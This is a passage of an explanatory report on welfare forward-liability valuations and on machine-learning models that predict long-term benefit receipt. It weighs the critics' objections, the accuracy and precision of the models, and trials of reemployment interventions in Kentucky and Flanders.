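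The government adopted the approach in 2011 and applied it first to 16- and 17-year-olds and to lone mothers aged 16 to 18. According to James, the arrangements that followed included a yearly valuation, an advisory board from outside the public service and a monitor in the Treasury. The ministry gave low-liability clients "light-touch" services and moved staff and money towards intensive case management for those with high needs. Chapple writes that by 2013 forward liability was the main tool for managing the performance of Work and Income, the ministry's benefits and employment service.

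Australia followed with lifetime-cost valuations by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Sansone and Zhu date to 2016 and 2019. The government chose groups for its Try, Test and Learn initiative based on their cost, whether they already had adequate services, and how they might respond to new ones.

### Ways to make the figure fall

Ellie's $119,000 drops out of a valuation of current recipients if she finds a steady job, if the agency stops her benefit because she missed an appointment and she ends up on a friend's sofa with no income, or if she moves in with a partner whose wages put her over the means-test limit. A valuation that included past recipients would keep part of the $119,000 because she might claim again, but the formula still has no term for whether she is working.

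Liability also depends on benefit rates. If the government cut every rate by a tenth, every liability would fall by a tenth. Graham's would drop from $152,000 to $136,000 and he would lose $1,500 a year, but nobody would be closer to work. New Zealand's 2015 budget raised benefits for families with children by up to $25 a week. According to the NZ Herald, this child hardship package added $1.5 billion to the country's liability.

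A change in the discount rate alters the liability even though nobody's circumstances have changed. Raising the rate from 3% to 5% would reduce Graham's liability by 12% and Ellie's by 28%, because many of her expected payments are decades away.

Greenfield had warned that if the government saved money by restricting eligibility without getting people into work, the likely results were more homelessness, higher health and justice costs, and lower productivity. He argued that a fall in liability could indicate wider gains to society only if it came from more people working. He wanted employment to be the main aim, with lower costs as the consequence.

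Ministers and officials therefore needed to know why the liability had fallen. According to James's summary of their 2014 paper, two ministry officials, Damian Edwards and Eric Judd, claimed that the valuation let them separate the effects of management and policy from those of the economy. Greenfield had said this would be difficult and need additional information. When the third actuarial report showed a large fall in the liability, the minister, Paula Bennett, credited the government's efforts to get people into paid work. The NZ Herald noted that just under half of the fall came from people leaving benefits or not joining them. Only $1 billion of the savings concerned sole parents, the main target of tougher job-search rules.

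### Chapple's objection

Chapple, a former chief economist at the ministry, argued that forward liability measured the wrong kind of cost. A benefit moves money from taxpayers to a recipient, so the payment itself doesn't make society poorer. The economic cost is the harm that taxes do by changing how people work and spend, which New Zealand's officials usually put at 20 cents for each dollar raised. According to James's summary, Chapple thought a proper cost-benefit analysis would therefore value a dollar saved on benefits at 20 cents and an extra dollar of earnings at a full dollar. Forward liability instead counts the full dollar saved on benefits and leaves out the earnings.

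Suppose three people each stop receiving $12,000 a year.

| What happens next | Yearly fall in benefit spending | Yearly gain by Chapple's method |
|---|---|---|
| A job paying $30,000 | $12,000 | $32,400 |
| A job paying $14,000 | $12,000 | $16,400 |
| No job | $12,000 | $2,400 |

Staff who have to reduce the liability have no reason to prefer that someone gets a better job, or any job at all, unless it makes a return to benefits less likely. Chapple concluded that the approach would lead to too much investment in cutting payments and too little in good employment. His method is also incomplete, because it counts every dollar of earnings as a gain and leaves out costs such as childcare and the value of the time people give up to work.

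Chapple also objected to counting welfare as a liability without counting its gains as an asset. A dollar is worth more to a poor recipient than to a better-off taxpayer, and people who never claim still gain from knowing that they could. Citizens may also value living in a society they consider just. Chapple thought these gains probably outweighed the liability, but he had no estimate of their value to compare with the actuaries' figures.

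His example of the danger was the Accident Compensation Corporation itself. He argued that it had met its long-term liability targets partly by reducing its support for injured people, whose complaints grew into a political scandal. He wanted regular, independent figures on how many eligible people claim benefits, how often the agency pays too much or too little, and whether its employment programmes are worth their cost.

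### The case for keeping the measure

Defenders replied that the figure was useful for what it showed about the recipients. Edwards and Judd reported that the largest group of long-term recipients had entered the system as teenagers without qualifications, after time in state care. They said the valuation gave ministers a strong reason to spend money on such people by showing what inaction would cost. They accepted that the modelling left out the gains from better health, higher tax revenue and less crime, but saw this as a limit on its scope rather than a fault in the method.

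When Labour replaced the National Party in government in 2017, Jenesa Jeram of the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, argued against dropping the liability measure. Her article, The New Zealand Initiative's *Labour should not ditch National's welfare measure*, argued that wanting measures of well-being was no reason to discard this one. In an extract in Kiwiblog's *Why the Government should track future liabilities*, she described high liabilities as the government's failure to help people into independence, not the individual's. Her main evidence was that people who first claimed before the age of 20 accounted for 75% of the total liability, which the NZ Herald put at $57 billion.

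That figure supports looking harder at young claimants, but it doesn't show how many of them the government failed. It includes everyone still in the system who started before 20, some of them now middle-aged, and leaves out people who claimed as teenagers and never came back. It also includes people disabled from birth, who may need support for life however good the services are. The state may also be failing eligible people who never claim, but the measure is even less help in finding them because they cost nothing.

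Jeram also argued that forward liability need not lead to harsh policy, since pushing people into unsuitable or short-lived jobs would not reduce the liability in the long run. This is true if those people soon return to benefits and the actuaries account for that. But the liability does fall when someone permanently loses eligibility or when benefit rates are cut.

Others accepted part of Chapple's case but kept the fiscal figure. Offsetting Behaviour's *Keep the Investment Approach* (2017) proposed checking every programme for harm as well as for its effect on long-term costs. The Spinoff's *Labour should keep National's social investment approach with one crucial change* went further by proposing to put well-being at the centre, including whether recipients' jobs were secure, well paid and compatible with raising children. Even one extra figure, such as the share of people who are in work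 a year after leaving a benefit, would distinguish Ellie, who has a steady job, from her friend, who is sleeping on a sofa.

### Receipt and dependence

All these definitions measure payments or work, but politicians often call the result dependence. McKnight and Kayitale's title refers to "long-term benefit recipients", while Francis's foreword describes 72% of single-parent families as "dependent long term", a group that would include Priya, who earns 25,000 dollars in wages. Pickles (2026) applies the word to the whole system, writing in *How we broke the welfare state* that Britain "fostered dependence where we should have enabled independence".

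In their 1994 essay *A Genealogy of Dependency*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon argued that before industrialisation, being dependent meant working for or living under someone else, which was normal for most people and carried little individual shame. As wage labour spread, white working men came to see earning a wage as independence, even though they relied on an employer for it. Dependence came to be associated with paupers, slaves, colonised people and housewives. In the late twentieth century, after women and black Americans had won formal legal equality, Americans increasingly treated any remaining dependence as a character fault, and applied the word above all to single mothers on welfare.

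Fraser and Gordon's history shows that calling recipients dependent passes a judgement on them that a payment record can't support, though it doesn't rule out that benefits sometimes keep people from working. Sansone and Zhu acknowledge that receiving welfare payments is not the same as being dependent on them, but they also describe four years as long enough to "identify long-term welfare dependence".

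Two mothers who receive an Australian parenting payment for all four years both have a share of 100%, even if the benefit rules discourage only one of them from working more. The first might be willing to work full time if she could find childcare. The second might have turned down extra hours because her payment falls by 40 to 50 cents for each additional dollar she earns.

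## How are the models built, and how accurate are they?

The economists Sansone and Zhu built their models from the records of Centrelink, the agency that pays Australia's benefits. About 5 million people aged 15 to 66 received some payment from it in 2014. The server holding the data couldn't process that many, so they used a random 1% sample of 50,615 people.

They used each person's records from 2014 to predict the share of days from 2015 to 2018 on which that person would receive income support. Because the benefits are means-tested, recipients update Centrelink on their income and living arrangements every two weeks. This makes the records detailed enough to show how much a person's earnings vary, as well as their total.

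Many of the 1,800 or so predictors overlap. The number of children, for instance, appears both as a count and as a series of yes-or-no variables. Some data are also missing, including education for 53% of the sample. Sansone and Zhu replaced each missing value with a zero and added a yes-or-no variable to mark the gap. One of those markers was the second most important predictor in one of their models.

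### Testing on people the model hasn't seen

A model with enough variables can overfit, which means it fits coincidences in the data used to build it. Suppose three people in one postcode all happen to stay on benefits for four years. A model with a separate term for that postcode will predict longer stays for people who live there, which is right for those three but may be wrong for everyone who moves in later.

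Sansone and Zhu added 2,456 postcodes to a regression that used personal characteristics and benefit history. R² rose from 62.0% to 65.0% among the people used to fit the model, but fell from 62.3% to 60.8% among other people.

To catch this, they set aside a fifth of the sample, 10,123 people, and fitted every model to the rest. The algorithms also have settings that an analyst must choose, and using the held-out people to choose them would spoil the test. So they divided the larger group into five parts, fitted the model to four of them and measured its errors on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been the test once, then averaged the errors. They did this for every combination of settings, kept the combination with the lowest average error, refitted the model to the whole larger group, and only then tested it on the held-out people.

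### Three algorithms and their combination

Ordinary regression gives each variable a weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. It chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. With 1,800 overlapping variables, it would overfit badly. The first of Sansone and Zhu's three algorithms, LASSO, deals with this by charging for coefficients. It minimises

sum over people of (actual share − predicted share)² + λ × sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients

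where λ is the price. Suppose λ is 2 and a coefficient of 0.1 on "moved house" would reduce the squared errors by 0.15 in total. The coefficient costs 0.2, so it isn't worth having, and the variable drops out. Sansone and Zhu tried 100 values of λ, and the best one left 323 variables in the model.

Their second algorithm, support vector regression, predicts a person's outcome from how closely their record resembles those of people in the training data. This lets it capture curved relationships and combinations of variables that a simple sum would miss. It also ignores small errors, which at the best-performing setting meant errors of up to 10 percentage points. However, it is hard to tell which variables mattered.

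Boosting, the third method, builds a series of small decision trees. A tree divides people with one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether they spent more than 300 days on benefits last year and then whether they are over 59. The second question can depend on the answer to the first, so age can affect the predictions for people with long benefit histories without affecting anyone else's. The tree predicts the average for each final group. Each later tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it. The best version had 31 trees with four splits each and used 72 variables.

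Finally, Sansone and Zhu combined the three sets of predictions in a weighted average, with weights from a regression of the actual outcomes on the predictions. This could improve accuracy only slightly, because the three algorithms' predictions were already almost the same, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

### How large is the improvement?

The table shows the results for the held-out people. Here, R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual shares. The last column shows the square root of the average squared error, converted into months out of 48, as a rough guide to how far off a typical prediction was.

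| Model | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The same prediction for everyone | 0% | 21.6 months |
| The government's three target groups | 6.5% | 20.9 months |
| Nine personal characteristics, such as age, sex and education | 30.6% | 18.0 months |
| Which benefits the person received in 2014 | 59.5% | 13.8 months |
| Best simple model (characteristics, benefits and location) | 62.5% | 13.3 months |
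| Ordinary regression on ten variables chosen by boosting | 72.5% | 11.4 months |
| LASSO | 74.7% | 10.9 months |
| Support vector regression | 75.4% | 10.7 months |
| Boosting | 75.5% | 10.7 months |
| The three algorithms combined | 76.3% | 10.5 months |

Sansone and Zhu's headline improvement of at least 22% refers to the rise in R² from 62.5% to 76.3%. The typical error fell from 13.3 to 10.5 months.

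The far larger improvement over the three target groups comes from an unfair comparison. The groups are those targeted by Try, Test and Learn (young carers, young parents and students on benefits), and the government didn't choose them by expected cost alone. The model based on these groups gives the same prediction for a 50-year-old on a disability pension and a 40-year-old who only receives family payments, because both are outside all three groups. Sansone and Zhu also didn't test their models against either the simple profiling tools or the caseworkers' judgement that Australia used to find people at risk.

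The best simple model is also at a disadvantage because it includes whether a person received each kind of benefit in 2014, but not for how long. It treats someone who spent two weeks of January on unemployment benefit the same as someone who spent the whole year on it. Boosting's most useful variable was the number of days on income support. When Sansone and Zhu put that variable and boosting's next nine most useful ones into an ordinary regression, R² reached 72.5%, about 70% of the way from the best simple model to the combined one.

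Changing the algorithm without adding information improved accuracy less. With only the nine personal characteristics, boosting raised R² from 30.6% to 37.3%. The Swedish study of jobseekers also found that good records mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Sansone and Zhu suggest the ten-variable regression for agencies that can't run machine learning for technical or political reasons. A caseworker could also read its formula. Sansone and Zhu needed boosting to find the ten variables, although an analyst might well have thought of counting days on benefits without it.

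### Long stays that had already begun

Boosting also measures each variable's influence, based on how often the trees use the variable and how much it improves the fit. The influences add up to 100. Days on income support in 2014 had the largest influence, at 69.5, followed by a marker for a missing number of jobs, at 11.6. Centrelink recorded jobs only for people on income support, so the marker identifies people who received no income support that year. These two variables and the other measures of benefit receipt in the top ten together account for about 90.

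Less obvious signs of trouble added little. Fluctuating income had an influence of 1.5. House moves were among LASSO's top ten variables but not among boosting's, so Denise's three moves in four years would hardly change her score under boosting. LASSO also gave a negative coefficient to the number of times Centrelink had suspended a person's payments, so people with more suspensions had shorter predicted stays, other things equal. They weren't necessarily doing better, because a stay also counts as short when someone gives up on claiming.

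The model mostly predicts that people will go on as they are. This works well in a sample where more than two thirds of people received income support either throughout the next four years or not at all. Graham, who has been on a disability pension for ten years, is very easy to predict, but his caseworker doesn't need a warning about him.

Some long stays on income support are retirements. Sansone and Zhu count the Age Pension as income support, and their sample includes people who were 66 at the start of 2014. A woman of 64 who moves from a disability pension to the Age Pension is on income support for all four years, which a training course could not have prevented.

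Sansone and Zhu checked how far their results depended on people with long benefit histories by removing everyone who had been on income support throughout 2011 to 2014. This group made up 28% of the sample, and about 61% of them were on disability or carer payments. Without them, LASSO's R² fell from 74.7% to 66.8%, while that of a simple model that included benefit history fell from 62.3% to 53.6%. Machine learning therefore still outperformed the simple model, and the predictions were still fairly good.

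But the remaining 36,358 people still include anyone with even a short break in those four years. Sansone and Zhu write that their models could identify people at risk "potentially even as soon as they register", but they report no test on new claimants alone. Days on benefits in the past year would be zero for nearly all first-time claimants, so that variable would hardly help the models tell them apart.

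### Who the model picks out

The people whom LASSO predicted to be at risk were a mixed group. Sansone and Zhu showed this with a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar records without predicting an outcome. It starts with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The analyst then uses statistical indices to choose the stage at which the groups were most distinct.

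The best division had five groups. The largest had 3,108 people and was older than the others, with 21% aged 60 to 64. Immigrants made up 31% of it. The second largest had 1,126 people. More than a third of them were under 25, and unemployment benefits were common. The third had 1,009 people, of whom 70% were women and 42% received parenting payments. Carers were over-represented in the fourth, which had 258 people. The last group had only five people, too few to describe without risking their privacy.

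Sansone and Zhu conclude that sending all these people to the same programme could do harm. The groups might help an agency plan its services, but people with similar records can have different needs. Two young men on unemployment benefit would probably land in the same group even if one needs a driving licence and the other needs treatment for depression.

### Predicting the future with yesterday's data

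In the main test, the models were trained on some people's outcomes from 2015 to 2018 and then predicted other people's outcomes over the same four years. An agency making predictions at the end of 2014 could not do this, because those outcomes would not have happened yet. It would have to train the models on an earlier group, perhaps with records from 2010 and outcomes from 2011 to 2014, and hope that the same patterns still held.

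Sansone and Zhu partly did this by fitting LASSO to outcomes from 2015–16 and using it to predict outcomes in 2017–18. LASSO's R² was 58.6%, compared with 52.2% for a regression with personal characteristics and benefit history. The advantage of machine learning was 6.4 points, about half its size in the main test. The typical error was 7.5 months out of 24 for LASSO and 8.0 for the regression.

This test was harder than real use because it left a two-year gap between the records and the period to predict, which an agency wouldn't normally have. It was also easier, because Sansone and Zhu tested the model on the same 50,615 people whose 2015–16 outcomes it had learned from. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so a working system's accuracy could be above or below 58.6%.

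Testing the models on a different place affected their accuracy less than testing them on a different period. When Sansone and Zhu fitted LASSO to people outside Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory and tested it on people living there, R² was 73.4%. But the whole study covers years when the economy was stable or improving, and they say the models would need retraining on data from a downturn.

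Models can overpredict long-term unemployment when the economy changes. In *From rules to forests*, a study from Catalonia, Junquera and Kern fitted four models to predict which spells of unemployment would last at least a year. They used spells that began between 2017 and 2020, and tested the models on spells from 2022. The share of new spells that lasted that long was 33% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and 17% in 2022. For all four models, the actual number of long spells in the test was only 50% to 60% of the predicted number. The models still ranked people about as well as models in other countries do. An agency that flagged the tenth of jobseekers with the highest scores might not have noticed a problem, but one that flagged everyone with a score above 50%, as Denise's does, would have flagged too many.

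### The billion dollars

Sansone and Zhu calculate that the people identified by machine learning cost 0.99 billion Australian dollars a year more in welfare than a similar number of people in the government's three target groups. This is the difference in cost between the two groups, not an estimate of how much the model could save.

Suppose an agency has one place on a course. The old rule gives the place to a student who receives $8,000 a year in benefits, while the model gives it to a disability pensioner who receives $20,000. Sansone and Zhu's method would count the $12,000 difference as extra welfare costs identified by the model, even though neither payment has changed. If the course would cut the student's benefits by 10% and the pensioner's by 1%, it would save $800 under the old rule and $200 under the model.

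In their conclusion, Sansone and Zhu write that better models could lead to "substantial savings in public spending" because the people identified cost more on average. This follows only if the help on offer works about as well for recipients who cost more as for those who cost less. They present no evidence on this, and they say elsewhere that their study can't show which programmes work or for whom.

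### A figure that doesn't add up

Sansone and Zhu also predicted time on unemployment benefits alone, but the data behind these results look wrong. The reported R² is 86.2% for LASSO and 83.1% for the best simple model, which would make long-term unemployment even easier to predict than long-term benefit receipt.

According to the article, 30.3% of the sample received unemployment benefits without a break from 2015 to 2018. The sample is 1% of the population, so that would be about 1.5 million people, who would cost about $19 billion a year at the maximum rate of $12,400 each. But Sansone and Zhu describe their $0.99 billion as roughly 10% of official annual spending on unemployment benefits, which implies a total of about $10 billion for all recipients. For both the 30.3% and the spending total to be right, long-term recipients would have to average no more than about half the maximum rate,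 even if nobody else received anything.

The 30.3% also doesn't fit the rest of the sample. Only 36.7% of people were on any income support throughout the four years. About 17% of the sample were on disability or carer payments and had already been on support throughout the previous four years. If most of them stayed, that leaves around 20% of the sample for everybody else, including parents, pensioners and the unemployed.

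A third oddity is that age alone accounts for 59.6% of the variation in time on unemployment benefits, compared with 17.4% for income support in general. It is hard to see why a benefit for jobseekers of all ages would depend so heavily on age. The most likely explanation is an error in the outcome variable. Whatever the cause, these results can't be used to judge how well a model can predict long-term unemployment. The main results use a different outcome, so the problem doesn't necessarily affect them.

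### Errors among 1,000 people

R² doesn't show how many people a system would flag by mistake. To assess this, Sansone and Zhu fitted a version of LASSO that predicts whether a person receives income support for the whole four years. Its accuracy was 88.8% and its recall 86.7%.

Of every 1,000 people in the sample, about 367 will be on income support throughout. With a recall of 86.7%, the model flags 318 of these and misses 49. An accuracy of 88.8% means 112 errors in total, so the other 63 must be people flagged by mistake. Of the 381 people flagged, 318 are therefore flagged correctly, a precision of 83%.

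These results are good, and much better than those of a simpler regression using personal characteristics and benefit history, which would wrongly flag 124 people and miss 95. But more than a third of the people in the sample were long-term recipients, a much higher share than among new claimants.

Suppose the agency applies the model to 1,000 new claimants, of whom 100 will become long-term recipients, and the error rates stay the same. The model would correctly flag 87 of those 100 (86.7%), but it would also flag 90 of the other 900 (about 10%, based on the earlier 63 out of 633). Just over half of the 177 people flagged would therefore not become long-term recipients.

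| Per 1,000 people | Sample, simpler regression | Sample, LASSO | New claimants, LASSO (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term recipients flagged | 272 | 318 | 87 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 124 | 63 | 90 |
| Long-term recipients missed | 95 | 49 | 13 |
| Others correctly not flagged | 509 | 570 | 810 |
| Precision | 69% | 83% | 49% |

The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

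where the base rate is the share of people who become long-term recipients and the false positive rate is the share of the others whom the model flags. The model hasn't become any worse at telling the two kinds of people apart. There are just many more short-stayers to make mistakes about. Accuracy hides the change completely: at 90% among the new claimants, it is slightly higher than before.

Even 49% is probably too optimistic, because new claimants lack the benefit history that the model relies on most. If recall fell to 60% and false positives stayed at 90, precision would be 40%, as in the example of 1,000 claimants at Denise's agency.

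German data are more informative about people who have just lost their jobs. In *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) predicted at the start of each spell of unemployment whether it would last more than a year. They fitted their models to spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016, so the models had to predict outcomes in a later period, as an agency's would.

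About 13% of the 2016 spells were long. When their best model flagged the 10% of spells with the highest risk, precision was 37% and recall 29%. Out of 1,000 spells, it would flag 100, of which 37 would be long, and miss 91 other long spells. When it flagged 25%, recall doubled to 58% but precision fell to 30%, so 176 of the 250 flags would be wrong. The flags are still useful, since random ones would be right only 13% of the time, but these results are far below the 87% recall and 83% precision that LASSO achieved in Australia. A year of unemployment and four years on benefits are different outcomes, but much of the gap is probably because long stays are harder to predict before they start.

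### Models against points systems

Many agencies already sort people with fixed rules, so the question is often whether a statistical model does better than those rules. The Catalan employment service scores jobseekers from 0 to 139 on their skills, work experience and the state of the job market in their occupation, using weights that officials chose by judgement. The score excludes past spells of unemployment, which Junquera and Kern found to be among the best predictors. Caseworkers overruled the system's group assignment in 20% of cases.

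To compare the two fairly, Junquera and Kern left out everyone who had taken part in a programme while unemployed, because a correct warning looks like a mistake if the programme then helps the person find work. They also left out people who spoke neither Catalan nor Spanish, because the service refers them elsewhere. That left 11,082 spells.

The first measure was the chance that a method gives a higher risk to someone who became long-term unemployed than to someone who didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. The points system scored 59.3%, and the best model, a random forest, scored 73.5%. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data.

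Out of 1,000 spells in this test, about 356 lasted a year or more. With its threshold set at half the maximum points, the system flagged 796 spells, including 303 of the 356 long ones. The random forest flagged 677, including 306 of the long ones. It therefore made about 120 fewer needless flags without missing more long spells, though it still flagged about two thirds of all spells. Junquera and Kern chose both thresholds, and the service might have set them differently.

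They also measured calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 out of 100 people with a score of 30% become long-term unemployed. The average gap was 22 percentage points for the points system and 4 for the random forest. Calibration matters if caseworkers tell jobseekers their scores, because someone who hears an exaggerated risk may become discouraged or take a bad job. But the comparison puts the points system at a disadvantage, since its points weren't designed as probabilities. The random forest was also less well calibrated on the full set of 2022 spells, where all the models predicted too many long ones and its average gap was 15 points.

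### Equally accurate models flag different people

An agency may not be able to choose a model on accuracy alone. Bach and colleagues compared two kinds of regression with a random forest and boosting. The random forest and boosting performed almost equally well, but of every 100 people each flagged under the strict threshold, only about 79 were flagged by both. The overlap was about 70 for the two kinds of regression, which differed only in whether they penalized the size of coefficients, as LASSO does.

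The models also selected different people. Plain regression picked older jobseekers than the other models did under the strict threshold, but younger ones under the looser threshold. Regression with a penalty on its coefficients picked people who were younger and had earned less in their last job than those picked by the random forest or boosting.

Suppose Denise is on one list but not the other. Her details are the same in both cases and neither list is clearly better, so whether she gets flagged depends on an analyst's choice of model, perhaps made without knowing that it would affect anyone. Bach and colleagues argue that agencies should therefore document which models they tried and why they chose the one they use. The lists differ less when the models flag more people. When the random forest and boosting each flagged a quarter of jobseekers, about 90% of the names were the same.

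### What caseworkers and claimants know

Psychologists have compared statistical predictions with human judgement since the 1950s. Bach and colleagues note that formulas usually predict exam results, job performance and the course of a mental illness more accurately than people do. The few studies of unemployment have had similar results. Junquera and Kern report that in a 2024 German study by van den Berg and colleagues, and in an earlier study by Arni and Schiprowski, caseworkers identified substantially fewer of the people who became long-term unemployed than a statistical model did.

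An agency could also ask claimants whether they expect to find work. According to Junquera and Kern, van den Berg and colleagues found that these expectations predicted remarkably well whether people found work, and a Spanish study found the same. Claimants know about an upcoming interview or a worsening back problem long before it reaches an official record. But they might answer less honestly if they knew their answers would affect their obligations.

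Caseworkers may also have information that the model lacks, even if their forecasts are worse overall. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, studied how jobseekers in Flanders came to receive counselling. Some asked for it, counsellors selected others, and the algorithm selected the small fraction who remained. The counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's chances of finding work that the risk score didn't capture.

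Suppose 100 claimants all have Denise's score of 62%, and 62 of them will stay on benefits. The model can't distinguish between them any further. If a caseworker talks to all 100 and picks out 20 who have something lined up, like the job in the café, and only 4 of those 20 stay on benefits, then 58 of the other 80 will stay, or 73%. The same caseworker could still predict less accurately than the model if she had to sort thousands of strangers from their files. Caseworkers are also short of time for these conversations.

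## Does acting on a warning shorten time on benefits?

An agency might know exactly who will stay on benefits long-term and still have no effective help to offer. Suppose a model predicts that 600 of 1,000 flagged claimants will become long-term recipients, and the agency sends all 1,000 on a course. Four years later, only 400 have become long-term recipients. The course may have made the difference, but the economy may also have improved, or the model may have overestimated the risk, as the Catalan models did. If the agency measured the course's effect by comparing outcomes with predictions, it would count the model's errors as part of that effect.

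Comparing flagged claimants with everyone else is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the help look less effective than it is. Flagged claimants will usually stay on benefits longer even if the help works, since the agency picked them for their high risk.

The agency needs to know what would have happened to the same people without help, and the most reliable way to find out is a lottery. If 200 claimants have Denise's score of 62% and the agency helps 100 of them at random, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the help. An agency that won't hold a lottery can compare people just above and below its threshold. Claimants with scores of 49% and 51% are almost the same, but Denise's agency flags only those with 51%. A clear jump in outcomes at 50% is therefore probably an effect of the flag and whatever follows it. This comparison is weak evidence about people with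 scores of 90%, and it fails if staff can change a score to move someone across the threshold.

Either design can still mix up the effects of the flag, the service and the obligation to attend. The flag might change how a caseworker treats Denise, or discourage her if she hears about it. The service might teach her something useful. The obligation might lead her to leave benefits to avoid attending, or result in a sanction. All of these could reduce her weeks on benefits, but only some would leave her better off.

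### Kentucky's letters

Kentucky ended up holding a lottery because of its budget. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) studied people who claimed unemployment insurance there between October 1994 and June 1996. The state's model scored each claimant from 1 to 20. Claimants who scored 20 were predicted to draw at least 95% of the 26 weeks of benefits available, and those who scored 16 were predicted to draw 75% to 80%.

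Each local office filled its places from the highest score down. If it had seven places left and ten people with the next score, a computer chose seven of the ten at random. Black and colleagues found 286 such ties between claimants at the same office in the same week, usually involving only a handful of people. Across all the ties, 1,236 claimants had to take part and 745 did not have to.

The chosen claimants received a letter saying that they were legally required to use job-search services and could lose their benefits if they didn't. About three quarters of those who came to the first meeting were referred to activities such as job-search workshops, which typically took four to six hours. Only 14% were referred to education or training.

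| Outcome | Effect of being chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks on unemployment benefit | 2.2 fewer | 1.2 to 3.2 fewer |
| Benefits received | $143 less | $340 less to $53 more |
| Earnings in the following year | $1,054 more | $98 less to $2,207 more |
| Share who used up their benefits | 2.4 points lower | 6.9 points lower to 2.1 points higher |

The first two rows are inconsistent. At an average payment of $168 a week, 2.2 fewer weeks should have saved about $370, but the saving of $143 implies a reduction of only 0.85 weeks. Black and colleagues traced part of the mismatch to people who claimed again, because the state sometimes updated the money paid in their records but not the number of weeks. They concluded that 2.2 weeks was probably somewhat too high. A reduction of about one week would also be closer to the results of similar experiments. Mandatory job-search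 help cut time on benefits by 1.13 weeks in Washington, DC, and by 0.41 weeks in Florida, where agencies also used profiling to choose participants.

Much of the effect appeared before the services could have helped, because the claimants who left early hadn't attended a workshop. About 13% of the chosen claimants left after two weeks of payments, compared with 4% of the others, which opened a gap of 8.3 percentage points in the share still on benefits. The gap peaked at 11 points in week 12, so three quarters of it had appeared within two weeks, around the time the letters arrived.

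This doesn't mean that the letter caused three quarters of the reduction in weeks, because someone who left in week 2 might otherwise have left in week 5 or week 25. The services may also have helped, since the chosen claimants continued to leave slightly faster for most of the following months, though the continuing obligation could also explain that.

Many of the early leavers had apparently gone back to work sooner. The chosen claimants earned an average of $525 more than the others in the first three months and $344 more in the next three, after which there was no clear difference. The records leave out informal work and jobs in other states, so some of the apparent gain could come from people who had been working off the books. Some of the new jobs didn't last. The chosen claimants were 6 percentage points more likely to have a break in their time on benefits, which suggests that some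 left and then had to return.

The programme cost the state about $12 per person, or $22 including setup. These figures exclude long-term training by outside providers and claimants' time. Even so, a saving of around $143 would cover the programme's cost several times over.

The Kentucky study has a more basic limitation as evidence on early-warning systems, because it measured the effect of calling people in, not the value of choosing them by score. The state's economy was so strong that the offices called in 83% of all claimants, including many with low risk scores. And because unemployment insurance ended after 26 weeks, the study can't show whether a letter prevents someone from spending years on a means-tested benefit.

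### An earlier invitation in Flanders

*Is There a Rationale to Contact the Unemployed Right from the Start?* (Van Landeghem, Cörvers and de Grip, 2017) reports an experiment at a Flemish employment office that tested whether acting sooner helps. It covered 1,549 people aged 25 to 49 who became unemployed in a fairly poor coastal area between January 2014 and January 2015. The office invited people born on even days of the month to an information session within their first four weeks of unemployment, and those born on odd days after four to five months.

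The session lasted about two and a half hours. Staff explained services and subsidies, demonstrated the office's website and helped people improve their online profiles. A caseworker then spoke briefly with each person. Attendance was compulsory. The office could remove someone from its register for ignoring both the invitation and a reminder, and another agency could then cut their benefits.

Van Landeghem and colleagues counted who found work in the first 120 days, before the second group's invitations went out. On any given day, people with an early invitation were 11% more likely to find a job than those still waiting for one. With a sample of this size, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.19).

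The result was much stronger for people with little education, about 31% of the sample. Their daily chance of finding a job was 50% higher with an early invitation, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 9%. By day 120, the share of them in work was about 10 percentage points higher. An early invitation made no consistent difference among better-educated people.

Subgroup results need caution, because a study that tests enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance. Van Landeghem and colleagues had a good reason to look at people with little education, who found work more slowly, but the sample included only about 480 of them. Foreigners without a birth certificate were another possible problem, because officials often register them as born on the first of the month, an odd day. Leaving out the 12 foreigners with that birthday made the effect a little smaller, but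 it remained statistically significant.

As in Kentucky, the session may have mattered less than the invitation. Only a third of people invited early ever attended, and half of those who did went more than 56 days after becoming unemployed. But among people with little education, the employment gap began to widen around day 30. The invitation may have made people feel watched, or reminded them that others expected them to look for work. Van Landeghem and colleagues call this explanation speculative, because the people who attended were also the hardest to place, and the session could have helped them in ways that a simple comparison would not show.

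In a German experiment, Altmann and colleagues sent jobseekers a brochure four to eight weeks after they lost their jobs. It covered the job market, ways to search for work and the consequences of unemployment. People who received it left unemployment slightly faster, at least among those at risk of staying unemployed for a long time. So information can have some effect without a compulsory session.

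The Flemish invitation cost about 26 euros per person. It added an estimated 4.7 working days over the four months among people with little education, whose benefits cost 38 euros per person per day. If every extra day of work had been taken from someone in the comparison group, the true gain would be half as large but would still cover the cost.

The experiment didn't use a risk score, although low education works as a crude one. It also had no uninvited group for comparing long-term results, because everyone still unemployed after a few months was due to get an invitation.

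### New Zealand's Youth Service

New Zealand's Youth Service comes closer to an early-warning system, because it scores teenagers before most of them are old enough for an adult benefit. Early help also has support in Britain, where the Learning and Work Institute's *What works to support 15 to 24 year olds at risk* (2026) describes growing evidence that help at turning points such as age 16 can keep young people in education or work.

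The part of the service that uses the score is voluntary and is for 16- and 17-year-olds, and some 15-year-olds, who are at risk of not being in employment, education or training ("NEET"). Community organisations give each participant a coach, who helps them make a plan and deals with obstacles such as transport, poor mental health or not having a driving licence.

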